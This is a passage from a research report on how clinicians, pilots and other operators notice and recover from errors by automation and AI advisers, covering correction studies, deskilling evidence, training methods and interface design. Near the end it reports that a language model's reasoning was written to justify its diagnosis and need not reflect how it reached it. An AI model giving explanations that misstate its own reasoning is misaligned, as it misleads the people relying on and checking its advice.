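Rejection alone resolved hardly any more errors than saying nothing. A supervisor who rightly distrusts a decision but can't say what is wrong with it would gain little by asking these systems to try again. The same correction written as ordinary prose resolved 72.6% of errors, so the improvement came from the correction's content rather than its format.

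But only 39.6% of the errors that received a structured correction ended in a safe recovery, meaning that the system resolved the error, made a clinically defensible decision at the next stage, and created no new unsafe problem within two stages. In another 21.4%, it fixed the original error but then created a new unsafe problem. In the remaining 12.6% where it fixed the error, its next decision was still not defensible.

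An AI model wrote the corrections, using another model's description of each error. Clinicians rated 72% of them as valid and 9% as introducing a new risk, so bad corrections explain only some of the new problems. Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems also kept relying on a correction after new test results had made it out of date. Claims unsupported by the current evidence made up 21% of the new unsafe problems after a structured correction and 13% after a rejection. This fits their explanation, but most of the new problems were of other kinds.

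The clinicians agreed that there was an error to correct in only 84 of the 150 cases. Among those 84, structured corrections resolved errors even more reliably than rejections did, by 54 percentage points, and again led to more new problems. The main pattern therefore does not depend on the disputed cases. The audit can't show how often a busy doctor would write a correction this complete, or how the systems would respond to it.

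For an urgent drug dose, the doctor should change the prescription directly and then tell the machine, because waiting to see whether it applies the correction puts the patient at risk. On a long task that only the machine can finish in time, the person may have to correct it through instructions, and should then check several of its later decisions.

### How far back to go

A machine may build several steps on an error before anyone notices it. *Diagnosis and Recovery in AI Workflows with Scarce Expert Capacity* (Zhou, Zhang and Peng, 2026) models the choice of where to restart. Redoing only the last step may preserve an earlier error, while starting again discards good work. It is best to restart just before the earliest error, but the person often doesn't know where that is.

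Suppose an AI agent spends 30 minutes preparing data, 20 analysing it and 10 writing a recommendation, which turns out to be wrong. Suppose also that the earliest error has a 50% chance of being in the last step. Starting again takes 60 minutes. Redoing the last step first, and starting again only if that fails, takes 10 + 0.5 × 60 = 40 minutes on average and 70 minutes at worst.

The quicker approach is safe only if someone can tell whether the error has gone. If half of these repairs leave the error in place and the check misses half of those errors, a quarter of the repairs (0.5 × 0.5) will leave a wrong recommendation that people believe is fixed. In Zhou and colleagues' model, the system treats earlier work as trustworthy only after formal certification, because an ordinary test can pass work that still contains an error.

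### The check afterwards

The following procedure draws on these findings. It is a proposal, not an established standard.

1. Re-examine the person or process that the error affected, and work out the corrected answer again from the original evidence.
2. Trace what else used the wrong output, and what else used the faulty information behind it.
3. Decide which of the machine's outputs people can still use, and what it must do before they trust the rest.
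4. Record the error, the correction and whatever remains unchecked.

In an invented example, a hospital program calculates doses of an injected blood thinner. The rule is 1 mg per kilogram of body weight every 12 hours, or every 24 hours if the patient's kidneys clear less than 30 ml of blood a minute. An elderly man weighs 60 kg, but a clinic has recorded his weight in pounds, as 132, and the program reads the number as kilograms. Six hours after his first injection, a pharmacist sees the dose and knows it can't be right. She tells the ward to hold the next dose and weigh him.

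| Response | Dose | Total per day |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the program | 132 mg every 12 hours | 264 mg |
| Reduce the program's dose to something that looks cautious | 100 mg every 12 hours | 200 mg |
| Correct the weight only | 60 mg every 12 hours | 120 mg |
| Correct the weight and the kidney estimate | 60 mg every 24 hours | 60 mg |

Although the reduced dose looks cautious, it is anchored to the original and is still more than three times the right amount. Correcting the weight only in the dose calculation leaves a second error, because the program also used the wrong weight to estimate how well the man's kidneys work. It put their clearance at 55 ml a minute, but the right weight gives 25. The pharmacist finds this error only if she redoes the whole calculation. A colleague who checks her answer should start from the man's weight and blood results, without seeing either dose.

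The man has already received more than two days' worth of the drug. Doctors need to look for bleeding, test his blood and decide when he can safely have the next injection, because even the right dose could be harmful if he gets it too soon. Someone must also restart the drug. If everyone assumes a colleague will, the pharmacist's correction will leave him without treatment for his blood clot.

A missing treatment is easy to overlook. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But it warns that omissions may be particularly hard to find, because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. The pharmacist should therefore write down when the next dose is due and who will make sure he gets it. She should also arrange to repeat the calculation after each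 new kidney test, because one injection a day will be too little if his kidneys recover.

Next, she looks for other errors connected to the wrong weight, since changing one prescription won't correct them. The wrong weight may have affected his antibiotic dose, and another doctor may have copied the false kidney estimate into a letter. The clinic may also have recorded other patients' weights in pounds.

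The program's arithmetic was correct, so it will give this man the right dose once someone corrects his weight. Its doses for other patients from the same clinic may still be wrong. Staff should weigh those patients again and calculate their doses by hand until the hospital has fixed the units and tested the program on cases with known answers. They can keep using the program for patients whose weights they have confirmed.

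A short run of correct answers is weak evidence that a program has been fixed. If it makes no errors in *n* representative test cases, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. That limit is about 10% after 30 cases without an error, and it takes about 300 to lower it to 1%. The cases must also include the conditions that caused the failure. Three hundred correct doses for patients weighed in kilograms would not show that the program can handle a weight in pounds.

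The pharmacist should record the dose the program recommended, the weight it used, when the man received the injection and how she noticed the error. She should also record the corrected dose, her reasoning and who is responsible for the next check. Without this record, the next shift could be as poorly informed as the second Lion Air crew. The most important entry for the next shift may be the list of patients from the same clinic whom nobody has weighed yet.

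## Training people to recover

The pharmacist could correct the overdose because she knew how to work out a dose without the program. People usually need this kind of skill to recover from a machine's mistake, both to judge whether an answer is plausible and to do the task themselves when it isn't. Training therefore has to maintain this skill, which Bainbridge expected to fade with disuse, as well as prepare people for the machine's failures.

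### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots in a simulator. They measured how far the aircraft strayed from the correct path as each pilot flew an approach to a runway by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and rely heavily on automation, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

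This is good evidence that hand-flying needs regular practice, but it does not isolate the effect of automation. Long-haul pilots make few landings partly because their flights are long, with or without an autopilot. The researchers also compared different pilots at one time instead of following the same pilots as their practice declined.

Pilots may lose the cognitive skills of manual flying more than the physical ones. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler (2014) graded 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator while varying how much automation they could use. The pilots mostly still scanned the instruments and controlled the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next, and recognising failed instruments.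 Practising only hand-steering would therefore leave out the tasks these pilots found hardest.

### Colonoscopy after the arrival of AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and switched it on for some days and off for others. It compared colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced the AI with those done on AI-off days in the three months after. The same 19 endoscopists did them all, and each had already done more than 2,000.

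Before the AI was introduced, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

The main objection is that the centres were seeing different patients. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the period after AI was introduced, with or without its help, against 795 in the period before. Even with AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower share than before they had it, though the difference was not statistically significant. This could be because the patients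 had fewer adenomas to find, or because a loss of skill affected the endoscopists' work even with the AI on.

The fall was also uneven. Detection rates fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, so the women account for about two-thirds of the overall fall. Centres that started with high detection rates fell furthest. Some of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not tell whether people were looking less carefully or for less time. In a published reply to letters about the study, three of them called it "hypothesis-generating".

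A Norwegian trial tested the idea more directly by taking the AI away. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They measured the share of patients in whom the endoscopists found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

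| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced group while they had it. Afterwards, neither group performed significantly better or worse than before, and the inexperienced group's apparent gain almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients.

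The Norwegian trial does not rule out a smaller loss than the Polish estimate. For the experienced group, the unadjusted confidence interval runs from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%. From the same starting point, the Polish estimate would have meant a fall to about 21%. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it could not have shown a decline in finding adenomas that small. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists did no more than 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase.

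*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline over three years at a single centre where half the rooms had AI. The study compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. In the rooms without AI, endoscopists who had been good at finding adenomas got better, and the others stayed about the same. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the study, calls it reassuring but points out that the research team included developers of the AI system.

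A general loss of skill within a few months now looks less likely than it did from the Polish figures alone. But all the Norwegian endoscopists had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, and Okumura and colleagues excluded examinations by novices. A doctor who learns with AI from the first day might never acquire the skills these doctors already had.

### Practice with the machine off

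An endoscopist who finds fewer adenomas on days without AI may have lost the ability to find them, or she may have got used to waiting for the marker and stopped searching as hard. In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe a related change that they call skill reallocation, in which doctors give less attention to the part of the job that the tool does reliably and more to the rest. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that people need when the tool is missing or wrong.

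Their remedy is "AI-off practice", in which staff regularly work or train in simulation with the system disabled, and hospitals record performance with and without AI separately. Nobody in this exchange of letters tested it. Regular practice is a sensible guess from the evidence on long-haul pilots, but it would help less if the problem were inattention rather than lost skill. Researchers could test which it is by telling endoscopists just before an AI-off session that someone will check their results. If they immediately detected as much as before, they had not lost the skill.

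Turning off a useful machine also deprives patients of its help. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If a clinic with 1,000 patients a year switched the AI off for 100 of them, endoscopists would miss adenomas in about eight patients who would otherwise have had one found. The true number may be smaller, since Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials overstate the benefit because the doctors working without AI had already grown used to it. Practising on recorded examinations would avoid these misses, but it would not give endoscopists practice in steering the camera.

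### Warnings and real failures

People who can do a task by hand may still accept a machine's wrong answer without checking it. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tried to change this through training. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. During training, some only heard that the aid could be wrong, while others also saw it give wrong diagnoses.

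The researchers recorded how much of the relevant plant data each person looked at before accepting the aid's diagnosis. Those who had seen the aid fail checked more than those who had only heard a warning. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least.

The training therefore improved the checking needed to detect mistakes, but that does not necessarily mean it improved recovery. It is also uncertain how long the effect would last at work, where people would probably stop checking again after months of correct advice.

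Experiencing failures could also make people more suspicious of all advice, including correct advice. For example, a nurse might stop 45% of dangerous advice and 5% of safe advice before a day of staged failures, and 83% and 29% afterwards. She would catch nearly twice as many errors, but only because she had lowered her threshold for rejecting advice. Trainers need to record how often people reject correct advice as well as how often they catch mistakes.

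### Surprises in the simulator

Airline pilots rehearse emergencies regularly, but often in a form they can predict. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) compared how pilots responded to abnormal events presented as they are in training and to similar events that came unexpectedly. Pilots handled the familiar versions well but struggled with the unexpected ones, and their responses to those varied greatly. Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, take this as a sign that skills memorised in training do not carry over well to real surprises.

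In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues tested a remedy with 20 pilots in a simulated aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. Ten practised handling a set of control failures in a predictable way. The other ten practised the same failures with less warning and in more varied circumstances. All 20 then faced a surprise in which they had to apply what they had learned.

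The pilots with unpredictable practice took longer to identify the failures during training, but they understood and handled the problem better in the surprise test. Two further tests found no significant difference between the groups in how surprised they were or in how well they flew in general, which makes it more likely that the varied practice itself helped. Judging the two methods by how smoothly practice went would have favored the less effective one.

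The most direct evidence that training can improve diagnosis and correction comes from one small experiment with pilots. The failures were in the aircraft's controls, so the pilots did not have to notice that plausible advice was wrong.

People still need some knowledge to draw on during varied practice. *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures* (Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop, 2014) linked technical knowledge with better performance in ten Airbus A330 crews. The crews faced a fuel leak of 1.5 kg a second, which faults in the automatic fuel system helped to hide. However, the researchers did not train anyone, and pilots who knew the fuel system well may also have been more skilled in other ways.

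### A strategy for situations that fit no checklist

It is impossible to rehearse every failure, so Mohrmann and Field taught crews a general strategy. It has six phases:

1. Stabilise the flight path.
2. Deal with immediate threats.
3. Make a short-term plan.
4. Identify the situation.
5. Take appropriate action.
6. Make a long-term plan.

Crews should normally go through the first three phases once, to gain time, and then keep repeating the last three as they learn more. Many standard airline methods instead start with a diagnosis and go straight to a plan.

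Seven crews received a briefing document, a reference card and a two-hour session that included case studies and a simulated fuel leak. Another four received similar training and a new risk display, and three received neither. All 14 then flew a difficult scenario in a simulator. One engine began to overheat, and then lightning damaged the controls of the other. Without automatic thrust, the second engine would run only at idle or at very high power, and the automatic thrust kept disconnecting in some modes. A storm was approaching the airport the crews had left, but they had several hours of fuel. The researchers scored each crew on 30 desirable decisions and actions, such as checking the weather at nearby airports.

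The training did not produce the intended behaviour. Crews who learned the strategy without the display spent about three minutes longer on immediate threats than untrained crews, but no more time identifying the situation. The individual scores average 65% for both groups. The four crews with the display averaged 74%, but the groups did not differ clearly.

Most of the trained crews remembered the strategy only partway through the scenario, and some then went back over steps they had already taken. Mohrmann and Field think the training was too short for crews to absorb a new way of working, and suggest more practice, possibly starting months in advance. They also lost three of the six untrained crews to incomplete data and ran the experiment in two different simulators. The result suggests that a two-hour session and a card are not enough, but with so few crews it does not show that a well-practised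 strategy would fail.

Some crews did what the strategy recommends without much help from the training. Crews that cycled more through the last three phases tended to manage their route better, and crews that spent longer on short-term planning tended to do worse. These correlations were no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of correlations they had tested. Cause and effect might also be reversed, since a crew in trouble has to spend more time on the next few minutes. Woltjer and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 22 crews in two simulated scenarios, where good performance was associated with frequent shifts between immediate control and longer-term goals.

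### Learning by making mistakes

In *error management training*, learners try difficult tasks with little guidance and hear from the start that mistakes are a useful part of learning. When they make a mistake, they have to work out what went wrong and fix it. In most other training, an instructor shows people the right steps so that they avoid errors.

*Effectiveness of error management training* (Keith and Frese, 2008) combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants. Error management training beat the alternatives by 0.44 standard deviations on average, so a randomly chosen person from the error management group would outperform one from the other group about 62% of the time. The advantage was larger after training than during it, which matches what Landman and colleagues saw in pilots. On tasks that differed in structure from those in training, the advantage rose to 0.80 standard deviations,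 and the person with error management training would do better about 71% of the time.

That last result matters most for recovery, because a machine's next failure may not resemble its previous one. In much of this research, however, people were learning to use computer software and fixing their own mistakes. Someone who presses the wrong key usually sees that something is wrong, but a nurse looking at a wrong but believable risk score has no such signal. The training may therefore help her work out and repair an error, but not notice it. Making mistakes freely is also safe only in simulation or on tasks where nothing serious can go wrong.

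### Teaching people where an AI adviser fails

Users of a language model could also learn which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two measures to decide whether a pattern of errors is worth teaching:

coverage = errors that fit the pattern ÷ all the model's errors

error ratio = errors that fit the pattern ÷ correct answers that fit the pattern

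Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 30 of them on children's drug doses, and answers 60 other questions about children's doses correctly. This pattern of errors on children's doses has a coverage of 30% and an error ratio of 0.5. Users who don't use the model for any of these questions avoid 30 errors, but they lose 60 correct answers and still face the other 70 errors.

Stringham and colleagues considered a pattern worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5. On a set of school mathematics problems, they found five such patterns for GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, they found only one, which covered 11.2%. A user who learned that pattern perfectly would still get no warning of nearly nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors. The lessons also need updating whenever the model changes.

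Twenty people, mainly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, took part in a test of the teaching. Each person saw 20 multiple-choice questions and said whether they would use GPT-3.5-turbo to answer each one. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again. After the lesson, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting when the model would fail. People without a graduate background in computer science improved by 20 percentage points, and the others by 11.

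The average hides some large losses. Accuracy rose in ten categories of question, fell in four and stayed the same in one:

| Category | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Where people got worse, they seem to have applied a description to questions it did not clearly fit. Each category averaged only about 27 answers per round, so the exact percentages are unreliable. No group repeated the questions without a lesson, so some of the overall gain may have come from thinking about them twice.

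An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues (2023) used the same descriptions and found that people answering questions with the model's help became no more accurate. Stringham and colleagues argue that this test was too strict, because someone may rightly avoid the model and still not know the answer. Checking whether people rightly avoid the model is a fair way to judge whether they learned the lesson, but accuracy matters more for recovery, since a doctor who distrusts the model still has to choose a treatment.

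One randomised trial comes close to testing whether general AI training protects clinicians from wrong advice. The 44 physicians described earlier had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, and the flawed advice contained serious planted errors in three of six cases. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained physicians, so it could not measure the training's effect. Flawed advice lowered the trained physicians' performance by 11.6 percentage points. The training prevented 8.4 points of loss if untrained physicians would have lost 20, but none if they would also have lost 11.6.

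A trial could settle whether training helps clinicians recover from wrong advice by randomly assigning them to training or none, and then to correct or wrong advice. It should perhaps also include wrong advice from people, because Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Practice at checking any advice may therefore do more good than lessons on the peculiarities of AI.

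### What the training studies have not tested

| Training | People tested | What improved | What the test involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the aid fail (Bahner and colleagues) | 24 in a simulated plant | Checking the aid's diagnoses | More diagnoses from the same aid |
| Unpredictable scenarios (Landman and colleagues) | 20 pilots | Understanding and handling a failure | A surprise that drew on the trained knowledge |
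| A general strategy (Mohrmann and Field) | 14 airline crews | Nothing clearly | A new and more complicated failure |
| Making and fixing errors (Keith and Frese) | 2,183 learners in 24 studies | Performance, especially on new kinds of task | Mostly ordinary tasks, not a machine's errors |
| Patterns of model errors (Stringham and colleagues) | 20 volunteers | Predicting when the model would fail | The same questions again |

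The studies that dealt with wrong advice measured checking or prediction, which are both part of detection. When the later steps often fail, such training could improve detection and still leave most errors uncorrected. None of the five lines of research followed people from noticing a machine's error to checking that their own correction had worked.

Most of the tests also came soon after the training, while people may have to wait months for a real failure. If a program gives a dangerously wrong score once in 1,000 and a nurse reads 20 scores a shift, she will see a wrong one about every 50 shifts. If she works 150 shifts a year, that is once every four months on average, so training whose effect lasts a week would seldom help her.

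A fair test of the training also needs a kind of failure that the trainees have not seen. A nurse who has practised on cases where breathing rates stop arriving may learn to check the time of the last reading. That habit is useful, but it won't help when the readings are up to date and the program misjudges them.

### A training session for a ward

The proposed two-hour session below is for nurses and junior doctors on a surgical ward who use a program that scores patients' risk. It combines the methods above, and nobody has tested the combination. All the patients are simulated.

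1. Staff assess three patients with the program switched off, and write down the risk and their reasons. Evidence: recent practice predicted how well airline pilots flew by hand. Inference: the same holds for judging patients, and three cases are enough to be useful.

2. They assess several more patients, again writing down their own judgement before the score appears. Some scores are wrong, and nobody says how many. Evidence: seeing an aid fail made people in a simulated plant check it more than a warning did. Inference: judging first helps them notice the failure, as it may have helped the Imperial College doctors.

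3. The instructor varies the failures and their order. In one case the readings have stopped arriving, in another the program underrates an infection, and in a third it gives no score at all. Some correct scores look surprising. Evidence: unpredictable practice helped pilots in a later surprise. Missing warnings also deserve practice, since Sánchez reports that ten breast-screening readers found 71% of the cancers an AI had missed when reading alone, but only 39% with the AI's help. Inference: the surprising correct scores will keep staff from rejecting everything.

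4. Staff carry at least two cases through to the end. They stabilise the patient, call a colleague who is ten minutes away, work out which other patients the fault affects, correct the treatment and measure again. Inference: practising the whole sequence should help people complete it, but none of the studies above trained it.

5. The instructor lets them make mistakes and gives them time to put these right before stepping in. Evidence: this helped learners with new tasks, much of it in software training. Inference: it will also help people to repair a machine's mistakes.

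6. The group discusses where the program tends to fail, using pairs of similar patients for whom it is right in one case and wrong in the other. Evidence: descriptions of a language model's weaknesses helped people predict its errors overall, but made them worse in some categories. Inference: the pairs will show staff where each description stops applying.

7. About three months later, staff meet a kind of failure that was not in the session, during an ordinary simulation exercise and without notice. The instructor records whether and when they noticed it, what they thought was wrong, what they did and whether they checked the result, along with how often they rejected correct scores. Inference: three months is a guess based on how rarely real failures occur. If staff notice the failure but can't find its cause, the next session should spend less time on spotting wrong scores and more on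 tracing them.

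## Designing the interface for recovery

Staff use the interface on every shift, but months may pass between a training session and a real failure. If the screen on the hypothetical ward had shown "last breathing rate: 22:00" beside the low-risk score, the nurse would have had a reason to doubt the score and a good idea of the cause, though she would still have had to treat the patient. Most designs that researchers have tried also help with one step of recovery and leave the others much as they were. They also take up time or attention when the machine is right, which is far more often than when it is wrong.

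### Judging before seeing the advice

An interface can hide the machine's answer until the person has recorded their own. Any disagreement then gives the person a reason to look again. The Imperial College doctors worked this way and stopped most of the unsafe doses, though those doses were extreme. Dong and colleagues' raters also scored each video before they saw the AI's scores, but still missed more than half of the planted errors.

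Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To trust or to think*, tested several designs that make people think before they accept an AI's advice, including one where they decide before seeing the advice. These designs reduced overreliance more than adding explanations did. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a hospital that chose by staff preference might well pick the least protective one.

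Having people make their own judgement before they see the advice may also make correct advice less useful. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite research in which suggestions improved physicians' diagnoses when they came before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped when they came afterwards. A doctor who has settled on an answer may defend it whether the machine is right or wrong. Judging first therefore suits tasks where wrong advice is dangerous and people do fairly well alone, but it is harder to justify where the machine is usually better than they are.

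### Showing how sure the machine is

Showing an adviser's confidence beside each recommendation could help people decide when to check it. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) tested this with 131 students, who chose uncrewed vehicles for 200 simulated missions. An automated adviser recommended a vehicle for each mission and was right 75% of the time. About half of the students also saw whether the adviser was "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

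The labels made no overall difference to how accurately students used the advice. When the label showed lower confidence, students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, and took longer to decide. In signal detection terms, the labels shifted the students' threshold for rejecting advice but didn't make them better at telling right advice from wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a similar problem in a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, where pilots used an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Confidence information made the pilots less prone to automation bias, but many rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was right.

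Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, also found no benefit. In their second experiment, 56 students steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions, helped by an adviser that sometimes recommended turning the wrong way. The half who saw the adviser's confidence followed 60.6% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 51.3% for the other students, but the difference was not statistically significant.

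The confidence figures were a poor guide to the adviser's accuracy:

| Difficulty of the problem | Confidence shown | Share of recommendations that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 0% |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 27% |
| Difficult | 65–69% | 41% |

The confidence figure was only about ten points lower for advice that was wrong four times in ten than for advice that was never wrong. Students could hardly have guessed the difference in accuracy from these numbers, so the experiment is weak evidence against showing a confidence figure that matches the adviser's real accuracy.

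Rejecting the wrong advice did not obviously help either. Students who rejected it passed about 21 pixels from the other ship on average, while those who followed it passed more than 55 pixels away. Either the students chose poor turns of their own, or the "wrong" turns were not very dangerous. The adviser also weighed efficiency and the rules of navigation, so a turn could count as wrong without being less safe.

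Even an accurate confidence figure reflects only the uncertainty that the program can calculate. If the program on the ward treats a breathing rate from ten o'clock as current, its confidence figure will be as high at three in the morning as it was at ten.

### Tools for checking the automation

An interface can also let people check the machine's output against separate evidence. *Reducing the Costs of Automation Failure by Providing Voluntary Automation Checking Tools* (Bowden, Long and Loft, 2024) tested this in simulated air traffic control. The automation detected conflicts between aircraft and failed once. Some participants had an optional tool that reliably showed whether two aircraft would pass too close to each other.

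People who had both the automation and the checking tool responded to the failure faster and raised fewer false alarms than people who had only the automation. But they responded more slowly than people who did the whole task by hand with the same tool. Both groups with the tool started using it at about the same time, so late detection does not seem to explain the delay. Bowden and colleagues suggest that people with automation needed time to decide whether to believe the tool or the automation, which had been right until then. A checking tool may therefore need to show why it deserves more trust than the automation it contradicts.

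The tool must also keep working when the automation fails. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) examines air traffic control with two kinds of automation, one of which does less of the task. It concludes that providing both could help when only the more automated one fails, but could do harm if both fail. On the ward, a button that shows the raw readings with their times would therefore be a better check than a second risk score calculated from the same chart.

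### What transparency improves

*Transparency* in this research means showing people what a machine is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen next. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review of 17 experiments, found that transparency generally improved people's performance and awareness of the situation. It did not add to their workload when they were responding to a machine's proposals or supervising it. Results varied between tasks. About half of the experiments concerned military work, often with drones.

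Tatasciore and colleagues tested a more transparent version of their adviser, which showed the conditions it had taken into account and their predicted effects on each plan. Students used its advice more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload than with the less transparent version.

People can become more accurate overall without recovering from more of an adviser's errors. Suppose an adviser is right in 75% of cases, and people accept 80% of its right advice and reject 60% of its wrong advice. They then make the right choice in 75% of cases. If transparency raises their acceptance of right advice to 90% and changes nothing else, they make the right choice in 82.5% of cases but still reject only 60% of the wrong advice.

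A similar pattern seems to have appeared in two earlier experiments by the same research group, where transparency helped people accept right advice more than it helped them reject wrong advice. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment in which people with a more transparent adviser rejected less of its wrong advice. In another experiment, from 2023, transparency helped people reject wrong advice when they knew the adviser was less reliable, but not when they knew it was highly reliable. The 2023 result matters most for hospitals and cockpits, which mainly use reliable systems. It suggests that people there may not read the extra information closely enough to find a rare mistake.

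Pharmer and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they explained the adviser's rules in advance. In their first experiment, they told 72 students that the adviser weighed the distance between the ships, efficiency and the rules of navigation, which normally favour a right turn. The students followed 61% of its correct recommendations to turn left, compared with 48% in an earlier experiment where the adviser ignored the navigation rules. They followed 68% of its wrong advice, compared with 85% in the earlier experiment. But the adviser had also changed between the experiments, so the explanation may not have caused the improvement.

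### Explanations from a language model

Spitzer and colleagues tested whether a language model's explanations help specialists. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or more scans, with no time limit. One group worked alone. The other three had help from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Of these, one group saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, and the third saw a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short reason for each.

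Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those working alone and 7.2 points higher than those given only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

The figures for wrong diagnoses do not support this conclusion. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with a bare diagnosis. Reasoning seems to have helped more with right diagnoses, which radiologists accepted in 91% to 94% of cases, compared with 81% to 90% for a bare diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75%). Among cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning gave no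 significant advantage.

The ranked list did much worse. When its first diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis in 80% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possibilities can seem complete, so physicians stop thinking of others. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 made different errors in different formats, and only four of its 20 step-by-step diagnoses were wrong. Some radiologists might also have reached the same wrong diagnoses without help.

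The reasoning also takes about half a minute longer to read per case than the standard answer, at an ordinary reading speed, because it averaged 189 words instead of 63. Doctors may not use that time to look for errors. In the Imperial College simulation, they did not look at the explanations significantly more when the advice was unsafe.

### When an explanation exposes the error

An explanation can expose an error if it contains something the person can check without relying on the machine. "Low risk, based on a breathing rate of 16 at 22:00" gives the nurse a number to compare with the patient in front of her and a time to compare with the clock. "Low risk because his vital signs are stable" only repeats the mistake, and could make it more convincing by suggesting that the machine has examined his recent readings.

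A language model can produce the second kind of explanation at length. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, when the model gave a wrong diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, the explanation was never correct, because the model wrote the reasoning to support its diagnosis. A radiologist could still catch the error if the text described a feature that was not on the scan. But Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that language models' explanations don't always reflect how they reached their answers. A doctor reading a fluent medical argument might therefore look for a fault in the reasoning when the cause was a missing test result.

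When diagnosing a mistake, people may find information about the machine's state more useful than an argument for its answer. The pilots of Air France 447, for example, had no message telling them that their speed readings disagreed. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* argues that the interface should show what the automation is doing, both when it fails and when it works as designed. On the ward, this could mean showing which readings the program used, when they arrived and which ones are missing.

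Engineers who keep large software services running have a similar rule of thumb. Nolan (2023) warned in a conference talk that specific recommendations tend to stop people from thinking of other explanations. She advised that instructions for an alert should describe what has caused it before and how to check whether that is the cause this time, rather than simply state the cause. A hospital could write its instructions for a suspicious risk score the same way.

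### Evidence without a verdict

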